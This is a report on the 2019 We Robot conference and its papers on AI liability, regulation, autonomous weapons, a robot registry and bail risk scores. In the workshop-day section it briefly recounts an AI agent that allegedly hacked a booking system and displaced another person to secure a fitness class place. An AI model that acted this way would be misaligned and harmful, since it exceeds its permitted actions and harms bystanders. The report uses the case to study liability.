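# We Robot 2019 at the University of Miami: papers on AI accountability, automated decisions and robot liability

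## The conference, its format and its workshop day

We Robot is an annual conference on the law and policy of robotics. Law professors Michael Froomkin, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr founded it in 2011, according to Calo's biography in We Robot's *Presenters* (2019), and it first met in 2012. The founders wanted lawyers and engineers to start thinking together early about the conflicts robots would bring, as the journalist Wendy Grossman recalls in netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026). Grossman has written about almost every meeting in the column net.wars.

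The University of Miami School of Law, in Coral Gables, Florida, hosted the eighth We Robot conference on 11–13 April 2019. It had also hosted the fifth, in 2016, which Robohub's *Considering the future of law and robotics* (2016) covered. AI and Faith's *WeRobot 2019* estimates that a couple of hundred people attended the 2019 conference. Microsoft and Intel were among the sponsors.

By 2019 the word "robot" only loosely described the conference's subject. At the 2012 meeting, the engineer Bill Smart had distinguished robots from other computers with the remark "My iPhone can't stab me in my bed". But roughly half of the papers in Miami dealt with software that has no body, such as programs that score defendants for bail or sort documents for lawyers. Looking back on 2019, Grossman saw the nearest danger less in robots than in the "pile of math that does some stuff" that people call AI.

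### How a session works

Under the procedure in We Robot's *Program*, the organisers post the papers online a month ahead and ask everyone to read them. At the session, an expert discussant, rather than the authors, briefly summarises and analyses the paper. The authors reply very briefly, and the audience has the rest of the time for questions and comments. The founders borrowed part of this design from the Privacy Law Scholars conference, as Grossman mentions in netwars' *The end of cool* (2023).

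Ten papers had an hour each in 2019. Another six shared two ninety-minute panels, each with three papers and a moderator, so each panel paper got about half an hour. The organisers seem to have chosen discussants with some care. Bryan Choi, who led the session on Petros Terzis's paper about programmers' duties, studies tort liability for self-driving cars and worked as a software developer before law school.

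The audience debates a draft, so the published version can differ a good deal from the one people read in Miami. Tabrez Ebrahim's paper on the infringement of AI patents, for example, came out in October 2020 as an article on patent disclosure.

Competition for places was stiff. The organisers accepted fewer than one proposal in five, as they announced in January in We Robot's *Preliminary Program* (2019). That list had seventeen papers. One of them, by Anastasia Usova and Hallie Cho, on how users behave when an AI system's identity is disclosed to them, had dropped out by April. The final sixteen were these:

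| Paper | Authors | Discussant or moderator |
|---|---|---|
| The Reasonable Coder | Petros Terzis | Bryan Choi |
| Toward a Comprehensive View of the Influence of AI on International Affairs | Jesse Woo | Heather Roff |
| Reap What You Sow? Precision Agriculture and the Privacy of Farm Data | Karen Levy, Solon Barocas, Alexandra Mateescu | George Kantor |
| The Human/Weapon Relationship in the Age of Autonomous Weapons | Marta Bo | Madeleine Elish (panel) |
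| Through the Handoff Lens: Are Autonomous Vehicles No-Win for Driver-Passengers | Jake Goldenfein, Deirdre Mulligan, Helen Nissenbaum | Madeleine Elish (panel) |
| AI, Professionals, and Professional Work | Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz | Madeleine Elish (panel) |
| Robots in Space: Sharing Our World with Autonomous Delivery Vehicles | Mason Marks | Kristen Thomasen |
| The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment | Alicia Solow-Niederman, YooJung Choi, Guy Van den Broeck | Kristian Lum |
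| Emerging Legal and Policy Trends in Recent Robot Science Fiction | Robin Murphy | Kevin Bankston |
| Taking Futures Seriously: Forecasting as Method in Robotics Law and Policy | Stephanie Ballard, Ryan Calo | Karen Levy |
| Administering Artificial Intelligence | Alicia Solow-Niederman | Michael Froomkin |
| The Robot Koseki: A Japanese Law Model for Regulating Autonomous Machines | Colin Jones | Hideyuki Matsumi |
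| Why the Moral Machine is a Monster | Abby Everett Jaques | Jason Millar |
| Artificial Intelligence Patent Infringement | Tabrez Ebrahim | Kate Darling (panel) |
| The Death of the AI Author | Carys Craig, Ian Kerr | Kate Darling (panel) |
| Jack of All Trades, Master of None (on copyright in works made by robots) | Sarit Mizrahi | Kate Darling (panel) |

The table shows the programme after its last announced change, on 8 April, when the two panels swapped days. By then, Karen Levy had replaced Jennifer Rhee as discussant of the forecasting paper. Some notices for individual papers, such as those on the page headed We Robot's *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, still show older times.

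### The workshop day

The first day, 11 April, was an optional day of workshops. The organisers explained in We Robot's *Preliminary Workshop Schedule* (2019) that they wanted to give participants from many different fields a common vocabulary. Most sessions introduced the basic ideas of one field to people from the others. Froomkin announced a livestream of the main conference but not of the workshops, so this account of what the workshop speakers said relies mainly on Grossman's column about the day, netwars' *The Algernon problem*.

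Bill Smart and Cindy Grimm, engineers at Oregon State University, began with "This is not Magic", an introduction to the technology. They told the audience that AI is just software, that it does not know things, and that the problems come from its complexity. Smart dislikes the word "autonomous", because in robotics it means deterministic software running on a computer, or "teleoperation via computer code". Teleoperation is the control of a machine from a distance, so on Smart's view a person always controls the robot, through instructions given in advance.

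That is a useful corrective for a lawyer looking for somebody to hold responsible, but a court that knows who wrote the code still has to ask whether that person could have foreseen what it would do. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* described an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. People built the software and a person gave the instruction, but presumably none of them had the hacking in mind.

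#### Negligence and strict liability

Ryan Calo and Kristen Thomasen taught the next session, "Alexa, What's a Tort? It Sounds Delicious", on basic legal concepts. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog moderated. Grossman did not report on the session.

A tort is a civil wrong for which an injured person can sue, and much of the argument about robots concerns two standards of liability in tort law. Under negligence, a person or company pays for harm only after failing to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that American courts judge this by looking at precedent and expert opinion, and that they treat a breach of a safety statute or of industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even after taking every proper precaution. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous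 activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they weigh the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does.

Calo returned to the choice at We Robot 2026, in a paper with Veronica Paternolli that We Robot listed as "A Contingent Case for Negligence in Agentic AI". Grossman retells their historical comparison in netwars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026). Nobody could steer a nineteenth-century balloon reliably, so American law made balloonists pay for a crash in someone's yard however careful they had been. Railways disrupted far more lives but were predictable, and they paid only for negligence. If the comparison is right, the operator's control over a technology matters much more than the scale of the upheaval it causes. In return for the milder standard, Paternolli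 and Calo want companies to use AI agents to relieve people of tedious paperwork instead of displacing jobs. Grossman doubts that anyone should believe such a promise from the technology industry.

Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. An injured person would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is hard while norms of reasonable practice are still forming, but Calo expects even negligence law to push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

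#### Economics, social science and the moral crumple zone

The economics session paired Rob Seamans, an economist, with Beth Bechky, a sociologist who studies how people coordinate their work. Both taught at New York University's business school. Grossman describes a face-off between "things we can count" and the study of social structures, and compares it to computer security, where researchers had already learned that human behaviour and economics matter as much as technical knowledge.

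Madeleine Elish, Kate Darling and Ari Waldman led the session on social science and philosophy. Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, wanted people to speak of "integrating" a technology rather than "deploying" it, because "integrating" prompts the questions "into what, with whom, and where". Darling, who studied human responses to robots at MIT, described an experiment that placed robots in the homes of autistic children for thirty days. The results were very good while the robots were there, but the children began to lose the skills they had gained after the robots were removed. Grossman wondered what the skills were, and whether they had mattered to the children or only to the researchers.

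Elish was in the news that week for a paper she had first brought to We Robot in 2016, when the conference announced it in *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*. The published version, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019), uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

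Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted, and early headlines blamed human error. Elish grants that the operators made things worse, but the control room's designers, and the managers who had put up with a faulty filter for weeks, had shaped what the operators could know and do.

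She finds the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and sees a risk that it will be repeated with the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. These few famous accidents, chosen because they illustrate the idea, show how blame can be misplaced but not how often it is. That is enough to make "a human was supervising" a poor answer to the question of who was responsible.

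Automation bias, a closely related idea, is the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's output, or, as Hartzog put it at the workshop, to believe what the machine says. It helps explain why a supervisor fails to step in, while the crumple zone concerns who gets the blame afterwards. Grossman thought Hartzog's term too narrow. People may go along with a machine because they like it or because it has manipulated them. An official in a benefits agency may go along because they could lose their job for defying the computer. Training people to be more sceptical of software will not help an official who already doubts the output but is afraid to defy it.

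#### Advocacy and Japan

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, Kevin Bankston of the think tank New America, Katherine Pratt and Lucas Hernández spoke about advocacy. Bankston complained that science fiction has taught people to worry about "Skynet instead of housing discrimination" (Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films) and to expect lone heroes where communities need to organise. In a column, Grossman similarly argues that capitalists are using AI to take people's jobs, and that this is a different problem from AI taking them.

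The last formal session was about Japan's "Robotics 2020" policy. Fumio Shimpo, Hideyuki Matsumi and Takayuki Kato offered three explanations for Japanese affection for robots: television and manga, the Shinto belief that everything has a spirit, and a government strategy to make the country a robotics power, which had produced a 356-page guideline. Shimpo owned two dogs and also wanted an Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Kato, however, said "I personally don't like robots", which is a reason to be careful about explaining policy by national character. The day ended with a trivia quiz.

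### Posters on accountability

The Friday evening reception featured fourteen posters, and We Robot's *Posters* gives their abstracts. Brian Sites's poster was about criminal trials. The Confrontation Clause of the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but more and more of the evidence comes from what Sites calls "machine accusers", such as facial recognition, licence plate readers, automated laboratory equipment and software that estimates a defendant's future dangerousness. Defendants cannot cross-examine a machine, and the company that makes it may refuse to reveal how it works. Courts had mostly admitted such evidence without letting the defence examine how the machines worked.

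Sites (2020) later argued in *The Future of the Confrontation Clause* that courts should reinterpret the clause to cover machines. The matter is still unsettled. *Human Confrontation* (2026), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, addresses whether automated evidence should trigger the right at all and, if so, what confrontation would involve.

Tobias Mahler and Lee Bygrave of the University of Oslo introduced VIROS (Vulnerability in the Robot Society), a project that brought together lawyers, social scientists and robot engineers and ran from 2019 to 2024. They set out to examine three hypotheses. The first was that robots moving from factories into homes would force people to rethink safety, security and privacy. The second was that "soft law", or non-binding guidelines and standards, suits such a changeable field, perhaps with some basic duties in legislation. The third was that choosing hardware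 and software carefully would remove much of the danger.

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, asked why governments regulate some technologies early and leave others alone. She proposed that regulation follows the use of public infrastructure. Vaccines need the public health system and drones need public airspace, while factory automation sits on private property and had faced nothing stricter than guidelines, despite worker deaths. Self-driving cars fall in between, as "somewhat important". States pass laws about them, but none had changed its rules after two deaths in 2018. Her explanation is a conjecture based on only eight technologies, but it isn't needed to support her recommendation that agencies consider how much harm a robot could do rather than whether it uses public infrastructure.

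Bita Amani wrote from experience, as her digital identity had been merged with that of someone with the same name. Defamation law may offer no remedy when a machine makes such an error, and she worried that copyright in machine-generated works could make the error harder to correct. She asked whether there is a right "to be remembered accurately".

### The series since 2019

The organisers planned the next meeting for Ottawa in April 2020, but the pandemic moved it online and delayed it to September. They skipped 2024 to return to an April date, and met in Windsor, Ontario, in 2025. According to netwars' *Catoptromancy*, Jason Millar and AJung Moon took over the technical demonstration there, in which six people played the brain and sensors of a robot that had to find a purple shirt. Another exercise involved an autonomous vehicle that kills a cyclist, and Grossman again used Elish's idea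 of the crumple zone to predict who would be blamed.

The fourteenth We Robot conference, *WR 26*, took place in Berlin on 23–25 April 2026. The Robotics and AI Law Society hosted it, and We Robot named Froomkin and Calo as members of the programme committee. In the *WR 26 conference program* (2026), each paper presented on its own still has a discussant, and other papers are grouped into panels. The University of Oxford will host the fifteenth meeting on 22–24 April 2027, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *We Robot 2027*.

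## Legal arguments about liability and regulation

Four of the Miami papers are about how far existing law can be extended. Petros Terzis applied contract and tort law to programmers. Alicia Solow-Niederman wrote about administrative law and the AI industry, Marta Bo about autonomous weapons and war crimes, and Colin Jones about what robot regulators could learn from Japanese family law.

### The reasonable coder

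By 2019 police forces, employers and schools were using machine learning to predict who would commit or suffer violence, to assess job applicants and to rate teachers. While many researchers were trying to make such tools fair and transparent, Terzis (2019), in *The Reasonable Coder*, asked when developers should pay for the resulting harm. He feared that, without specific regulation, developers were exposed to strict liability, and he searched the contract and tort law of American states for principles that could support a standard of care for programmers.

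Terzis begins with whether software is a good or a service. This matters because the maker of a defective good can face strict liability, while a service provider is usually liable only for negligence. He then turns to duty of care, causation and foreseeability, which are harder to apply to machine learning because a developer may not know who will use a model, what it will learn from its data or what people will do with its output. He concludes that the classification will not matter much, because courts will judge "smart" software by negligence either way.

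In a hypothetical case, a police force buys software that scores emergency callers for the risk of further violence at home. It gives a low score to a woman whose partner has threatened her, no officer follows up, and the partner injures her badly. She sues the developer, which had trained the model on old police reports that included very few first-time callers.

Under negligence, she has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an injury. Choi (2024) explains how these elements would apply to AI in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. Courts usually assume a general duty not to create unreasonable risks, but they are reluctant to make one person responsible for preventing another's violence, and the developer would surely raise this. To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented.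 If checking the data would have prevented $200,000 worth of injuries, skipping the check was careless if it would have cost $40,000, but not if it would have cost $400,000, in which case the woman bears her own loss. She must also show that the police would have come to her home if the score had been higher. Choi thinks the developer gains little by pleading that the model was unpredictable, since anyone who releases a volatile system can foresee the general kind of harm it may do.

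Under pure strict liability, the developer would have to pay even if the check cost $400,000, although the woman would still have to prove causation. Product liability is less strict because she would have to show that the software was defective. Choi observes that courts now settle most questions about defects by asking what was reasonable. This is good support for Terzis's conclusion.

If software that screens job applicants wrongly rejects someone, that person has lost only money. Courts often dismiss tort claims for purely economic loss, so a claim under discrimination law might have a better chance. Several of Terzis's examples, such as hiring and teacher evaluation, involve this kind of loss. In these cases, whether tort law covers the loss at all matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

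#### What is reasonable software practice?

Bryan Choi, who led the discussion of Terzis's paper in Miami, has studied how to decide what counts as a "reasonable coder". In *Software As a Profession* (2019), Choi complained that courts and commentators had turned to immunity, strict liability and insurance to avoid examining how programmers work. His 2024 article explains that such an examination is hard because software engineers have long disagreed about good practice and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. The US government's framework for managing AI risk lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment".

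Choi has some hope that a consensus will form, because commercial AI developers are a fairly small group using similar methods. Until then, he suggests borrowing the standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A professional meets it by following an established school of practice, even one that most colleagues reject. Experts would have to tell a court what the custom is, and a developer whose conduct was obviously unacceptable would still be liable. The drawback is that an entire profession can have lax customs. Under ordinary negligence, Choi notes, a defendant cannot escape liability by showing that the rest of the industry was equally careless.

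#### Software as a product in 2025 and 2026

American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* gives the usual reasons: software is intangible, companies often license it instead of selling it, and its failures look more like poor service than manufacturing defects. Law professor Asaf Lubin surveyed all fifty states and found widespread inconsistency, according to the abstract in barnoldlaw's *Software* (2024).

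Some courts now assess the functions of a software platform one at a time rather than judging the software as a whole. A federal court in California introduced this approach, which the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) calls "defect-specific", in litigation over social media addiction among teenagers. As McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe the test, a function can support a product liability claim if it is more like tangible property than like ideas or free expression.

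Megan Garcia later brought a product liability claim in Florida against Character A.I., alleging a defective design, after her 14-year-old son allegedly became obsessed with its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that software is not a product, but the court refused to dismiss the claim on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The ruling let the claim go forward without deciding whether the design was defective, so it is weak evidence against Terzis's prediction. But it means that developers cannot count on negligence being the only standard. The law firm Anderson Kill thinks the same reasoning could apply to any AI system that makes consequential decisions, which would include the tools Terzis had in mind.

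Economic loss remains the main exception, because developers are nearly immune from tort claims for it. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, shows this with the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which disabled computers across the country and cost about $10 billion. NotPetya, a Russian-sponsored attack in 2017, cost about the same. Hackers slipped it into a Ukrainian company's accounting software. Most reform proposals cover only flaws that an attacker exploits, so they could make the Ukrainian company liable, though it could hardly have stopped the attack, but not CrowdStrike, which had apparently rushed its update.

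Musser would treat programming as a profession, as Choi does, and let only a developer's customers, or people in a nearly contractual relationship with it, recover their losses. This would keep damages from becoming ruinous, but it fits automated decision-making badly. In hiring, for example, the developer's customer is the employer, not the rejected applicant.

The European Union settled the classification in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly counts software as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under it, liability for a defective product does not depend on negligence, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Both rules would help the woman in the police example but not the job applicant, because the directive's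 recitals exclude claims based on pure economic loss or discrimination alone.

### Administering artificial intelligence

Regulators can act before harm occurs, while lawsuits come after it. By 2019, some people had called for an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the agency that approves medicines in the United States, or for a federal robotics commission. Solow-Niederman understood the appeal, since AI looks like other technical fields that agencies oversee. But according to the abstract on We Robot's page for the paper, she did not think such a body could deal with every area of AI.

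One of her reasons is that AI is fast, complex and unpredictable. Drug regulators can spend years examining a fixed substance for stated uses, but software developers can change a model every week, and tests in one setting may reveal little about how it will behave in another. Her other reason is that private companies dominate research and outspend the state, so a new agency would depend on knowledge held mainly by the firms it was supposed to supervise. Existing agencies, each responsible for one sector, face the same limits.

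Solow-Niederman's larger worry is that programmers make policy without appearing to. For example, a risk assessment tool might label a defendant "high risk" above a certain score. Lowering that score by a few points could send many more people to jail before trial, yet the choice looks technical and no legislature has voted on it. As companies make more of these choices, she warned, an era of private governance will begin and the public will lose democratic control.

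In the article, published in the *Southern California Law Review* in 2020, Solow-Niederman recommends that governments regulate the data AI developers need, instead of dealing only with the results of their systems. Rules about what data companies may collect and train on would give the public a say before anyone uses the finished product. The proposal doesn't resolve her own worry about coding choices, because two bail tools built from identical data can have different thresholds, and no rule about data will determine which is right. She offers data governance as an addition to other controls, so this weakness is a reason to think it insufficient rather than mistaken.

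Her prediction of private governance looks about half right in 2026. Public institutions still have a role. McWaters and Stubblefield describe American courts hearing product liability claims against AI companies, and the European directive takes effect in December. But courts examine a design only after someone has suffered a legally recognised loss, and a badly chosen bail threshold would rarely lead to a product claim. If judges also adopt Choi's customary standard, the industry will have written much of the rule that courts apply to it.

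### Autonomous weapons and the guilty mind

To convict someone of a crime, a prosecutor must usually prove a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) that goes beyond carelessness. Bo (2019), in *The Human/Weapon Relationship in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, asked what happens to that requirement when a soldier or commander relies on a weapon that selects its own targets.

Bo saw several ways the weapon could change what its user knows. It may be too complex and unpredictable for the user to assess the risk. Automation bias may lead the user to accept a wrong identification, while a soldier who distrusts the system may ignore a correct warning.

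These changes matter because the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge for war crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this excludes recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, the state of mind of a person who foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts the risk. The court confirmed this narrow reading in the Katanga case. For example, a commander might approve strikes knowing that one in ten of the people a system identifies as fighters is a civilian. The commander has accepted a serious risk to civilians but did not mean to attack them.

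Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argued for an interpretation that would cover such a commander. She conceded, however, that in most cases where people and machines select targets together, the user would not meet even the lower standard, because the machine has altered what the user perceives and people cannot accept a risk they do not see. The more a soldier trusts the system, the harder it is to convict that soldier, which is the most troubling form of the "responsibility gap".

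Prosecutors might instead charge someone for failing to stop a weapon, but *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) identifies an obstacle. Legal systems that treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act seem to do so only for crimes defined by a result, such as a death. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, so launching the attack is the crime whether or not anyone dies.

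#### Heller's objection

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that human soldiers do not meet. A soldier commits no crime if he destroys a civilian vehicle that he honestly believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Fear, anger and cognitive bias also affect human decisions. Heller expected autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets, and he thought an accountability gap was worrying only if it was larger than the one that already exists.

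Bo's 2025 reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the existing gap is real but rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapons. Armies mostly use AI together with people, and errors by one lead to errors by the other. Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. A source told *+972 Magazine* that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that he was male. If a strike kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to ask whether the mistake was human or mechanical. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors, so no one can say whether humans or machines make fewer.

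Bo's argument about the comparison is stronger. Heller's test is sensible in principle, but it requires numbers that neither of them has, and accuracy rates alone would not be enough. If a system cut the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5% but let an army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, mistaken strikes would rise from 10 to 50.

Her solution is less well supported. She expects courts to increasingly consider failures of supervision, whether the user could foresee and understand the risk, and the responsibility of programmers. Yet the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and she had found in her 2021 article that even a recklessness standard would not cover most cases. States would probably have to amend the treaty. Bo noted in reply that no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI targeting, so no court has tested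 any of this.

### A family register for robots

*The Robot Koseki* (Jones, 2019) proposed that a robot, for legal purposes, should be a machine that somebody has entered in a register. Jones, an American who teaches law in Kyoto, thought that writers on robots were wrong to start by proposing definitions of "robot" that no official could apply. The *Journal of Business & Technology Law* published the paper later that year.

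His model is the *koseki*, Japan's family register. Each entry covers a household, normally a married couple and their children with the same surname. Only Japanese nationals have entries. Registration often creates a legal fact rather than just recording it. A couple can hold a wedding and raise children together, but they are not married until they file the form. None of the twelve newlywed couples on an airliner that crashed in 1966 had registered their marriages, which reportedly complicated the negotiations over compensation.

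The register also prevents some violations. Bigamy is almost impossible in Japan because the registrar will see the first marriage and refuse the second. A current extract also proves that two people are still married, whereas an American marriage certificate proves only that they got married. Jones thinks features that are oppressive for human families could be useful for machines, but he does not recommend the system for people. It used to record details such as illegitimate birth and "untouchable" ancestry, and almost anyone could look them up.

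He chose family law because a robot, like a child, acts unpredictably while other people are responsible for it. American law requires parents to take reasonable care to control a child when they can and know they need to. If robots are "perpetual children", the register would identify their parents by naming the maker, the programmer, the owner and perhaps the user. Each entry would also contain an identification number and technical details. Registration could also require a remote kill switch, a "black box" recorder and proof of insurance.

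Legal rules could then refer to a robot's registry entry. Jones suggests, among other things, applying negligence to registered robots and strict liability to all others, which would give owners a strong reason to register. The registered owner would stay liable until someone recorded a sale. If the owner produced evidence that a thief or hacker had taken control, the burden of proof could shift. The manufacturer would be liable for the software unless someone else had changed it.

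A robot register would help a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot find out whose it is. It would also make insurance easier to sell. It would not show whether the maker had been careless or which of four registered people caused the accident. Jones admits that entries may be out of date and that open-source software may have no identifiable programmer. He also hesitates to let companies register as the responsible party, since people often form companies to limit their liability. Software without a body would be harder to register. Jones would allow a category for "primarily virtual" robots, but a register built for single machines has no obvious way to count a program that runs as thousands of copies.

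In 2010, Japan gave Paro, a therapy robot in the shape of a baby seal, a koseki (family register) that listed its inventor, according to the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back*. This was presumably ceremonial, since the real register is only for Japanese nationals. Registering a robot would help an injured person only if a rule attached liability to the registered name.

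Jones thinks an industry consortium could set up the register before any government acts, much as engineers developed internet standards. He wants some government involvement because companies might design the register to obscure liability. He disclosed in a footnote that he had applied for a patent on a robot registry system.

He expects critics to say that strict liability for unregistered robots would discourage innovation, and he doubts they will find evidence for it. But he has no evidence that registration would make robots safer, and he could not have found any in statutes and cases. Doctrinal argument can establish what an injured person would have to prove and when the law leaves that person with nobody to sue. Researchers would have to observe engineers and officials at work to learn whether a rule changes how a machine is built or how often an official defers to a machine's score.

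## Studies of automated systems in use

Several of the Miami papers start with technology already in use, namely scores for bail decisions, software that sorts documents for lawyers, sensors on farms, and delivery robots on pavements. Not all of these papers are fieldwork. The bail paper, for example, reads a statute closely and tests it with small numerical models. Later researchers asked judges what they do with the scores.

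### Risk scores and California's bail law

Most people who post bail in California pay a bond company a premium, typically 10% of the bail amount. They generally don't get it back even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). A 10% premium on $50,000 bail is $5,000, and people who can't pay often stay in jail until their case ends.

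On 28 August 2018 California passed the Money Bail Reform Act (SB 10), which would have abolished money bail and relied partly on statistical tools that score how likely an accused person is to miss court or be arrested again. Most research on these risk assessment tools asks whether they are accurate and fair. In *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment*, Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck (2019) thought this too narrow, because the statute determines who chooses the tool, who checks it and who turns its scores into decisions. Kristian Lum, a statistician known for work on bias in predictive policing, led the discussion in Miami.

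SB 10 split these jobs between the state and the counties. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for all the state's courts, would have kept a list of approved tools and written rules for validating them, which means checking their predictions against what people went on to do. Each county's superior court would have picked a tool from the list. Local staff would then have sorted arrested people into low, medium and high risk. Most low-risk people would have gone home, high-risk people would have waited in jail for a judge, and each court could have written its own rule for medium-risk people.

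Solow-Niederman and colleagues call this arrangement "algorithmic federalism". The statute required tools "demonstrated by scientific research to be accurate and reliable", but a tool that predicts well across California may predict badly in a particular county. Counties also differ greatly in size. In 2020, Los Angeles County had 6,129,494 residents eligible to vote and Alpine County had 924, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). A court in Alpine would need a very long time to collect enough cases to validate a tool on its own population.

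The article explains the problem with three examples that model what could happen under a law like SB 10 rather than measure the law in operation.

#### Proxies

A proxy is a piece of data that carries information about something else. Where one racial group has had less schooling than another, education is a proxy for race, so deleting race from a tool does not remove the influence of race. Solow-Niederman and colleagues imagine three otherwise identical counties where the same Black defendant without a high school diploma scores 0.5, 0.7 or 0.6, depending on how the county treats race and education.

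A hypothetical population of 400 people shows one way such a spread can arise. Half have no diploma, and police later rearrest 70 of the 100 Black people and 50 of the 100 white people in that group. Police also rearrest 80 of the 200 people with diplomas. A tool that uses both race and education gives a Black defendant without a diploma a score of 0.7, the rearrest rate for Black people without diplomas. A tool that uses only education gives the same defendant 0.6, because police rearrest 120 of the 200 people without diplomas. A tool that uses neither gives everyone 0.5, the overall rearrest rate. A county that jails people who score above 0.65 would jail this defendant only if it used the first tool.

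None of the three tools is clearly unbiased. The education-only tool uses no data on race, yet Black people average 0.54 on it and white people 0.48, because Black people make up half of those without a diploma and only a fifth of those with one. It also raises the score of a white person without a diploma from 0.5 to 0.6. A statute that requires accuracy and little bias does not establish which of these effects matters most. Somebody at the Council or in a county court has to decide, and Solow-Niederman worried in "Administering Artificial Intelligence" about this kind of policy choice being presented as a technical one.

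#### Simpson's paradox

Simpson's paradox is a reversal that can appear when someone adds groups together. In the article's example, white residents have a higher rate of degrees than Asian residents in each of seven counties. For the seven counties combined, however, the rate is 0.44 for white residents and 0.47 for Asian residents. Two invented counties are enough to reproduce it:

| | White residents with degrees | Asian residents with degrees |
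|---|---|---|
| County A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| County B | 320 of 800 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| Both | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) |

The reversal happens because most of the Asian residents live in County A, where degrees are common in both groups, while most of the white residents live in County B.

Suppose a tool lowers the score of anyone with a degree. The Judicial Council, testing for bias on statewide data, would find that the education question slightly favours Asian defendants, while each county court, testing on its own data, would find that it favours white defendants. If the Council then raised Asian defendants' scores to close the statewide gap, it would widen the gap in every county. The example doesn't show how often this would happen in real validation studies, but it does show that a law requiring an unbiased tool must also specify the level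 at which bias is tested.

#### Thresholds

SB 10 described high risk as a "significant" level of risk but did not give a number, so someone would have had to choose the cutoff.

Even when risk scores are accurate, a single cutoff can produce different error rates for different groups. Suppose a tool scores each person 0.2 or 0.6, and in both groups police would rearrest 20% of the people with the lower score and 60% of those with the higher, if released. In group A, 50 people out of 100 score 0.6, and in group B, 20 out of 100 do. With a cutoff of 0.5, the court detains 50 people from group A, including 20 whom police would not have rearrested. Those 20 are a third of all such people in group A. In group B, the court detains 8 of the 72 people whom police would not have rearrested, or one in nine. Separate cutoffs could even out these errors, but then two people with the same risk would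 be treated differently because of their group.

The scores may also be racially biased. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports the objection that the tools learn from arrest records, which reflect where police choose to look. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, a score of 0.6 corresponds to less actual offending there, so a shared cutoff treats its residents more harshly.

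Counties also have practical reasons to want their own cutoffs. In the year to June 2025, 53 of California's 58 counties ran a system that reminds people of their court dates, according to the Judicial Council of California. Someone who tends to forget appointments is presumably a smaller risk in those counties than in the other five. But if each county sets its own cutoffs, the same person with the same record could be released in one county and jailed in the next.

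### The referendum and its aftermath

SB 10 never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, which put the law on hold, according to KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California*. Law enforcement groups generally opposed the law. Many progressive groups wanted to end cash bail but warned that this replacement could jail more people. In November 2020, voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes to 7,232,380 (56.4% to 43.6%), according to the California Secretary of State's official result.

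The vote kept money bail, but all 58 county courts now use risk scores to inform release decisions, as the Judicial Council of California told the legislature in April 2026. The legislature had set aside $75 million for pilot programmes at 17 sites in 2019, before the vote.

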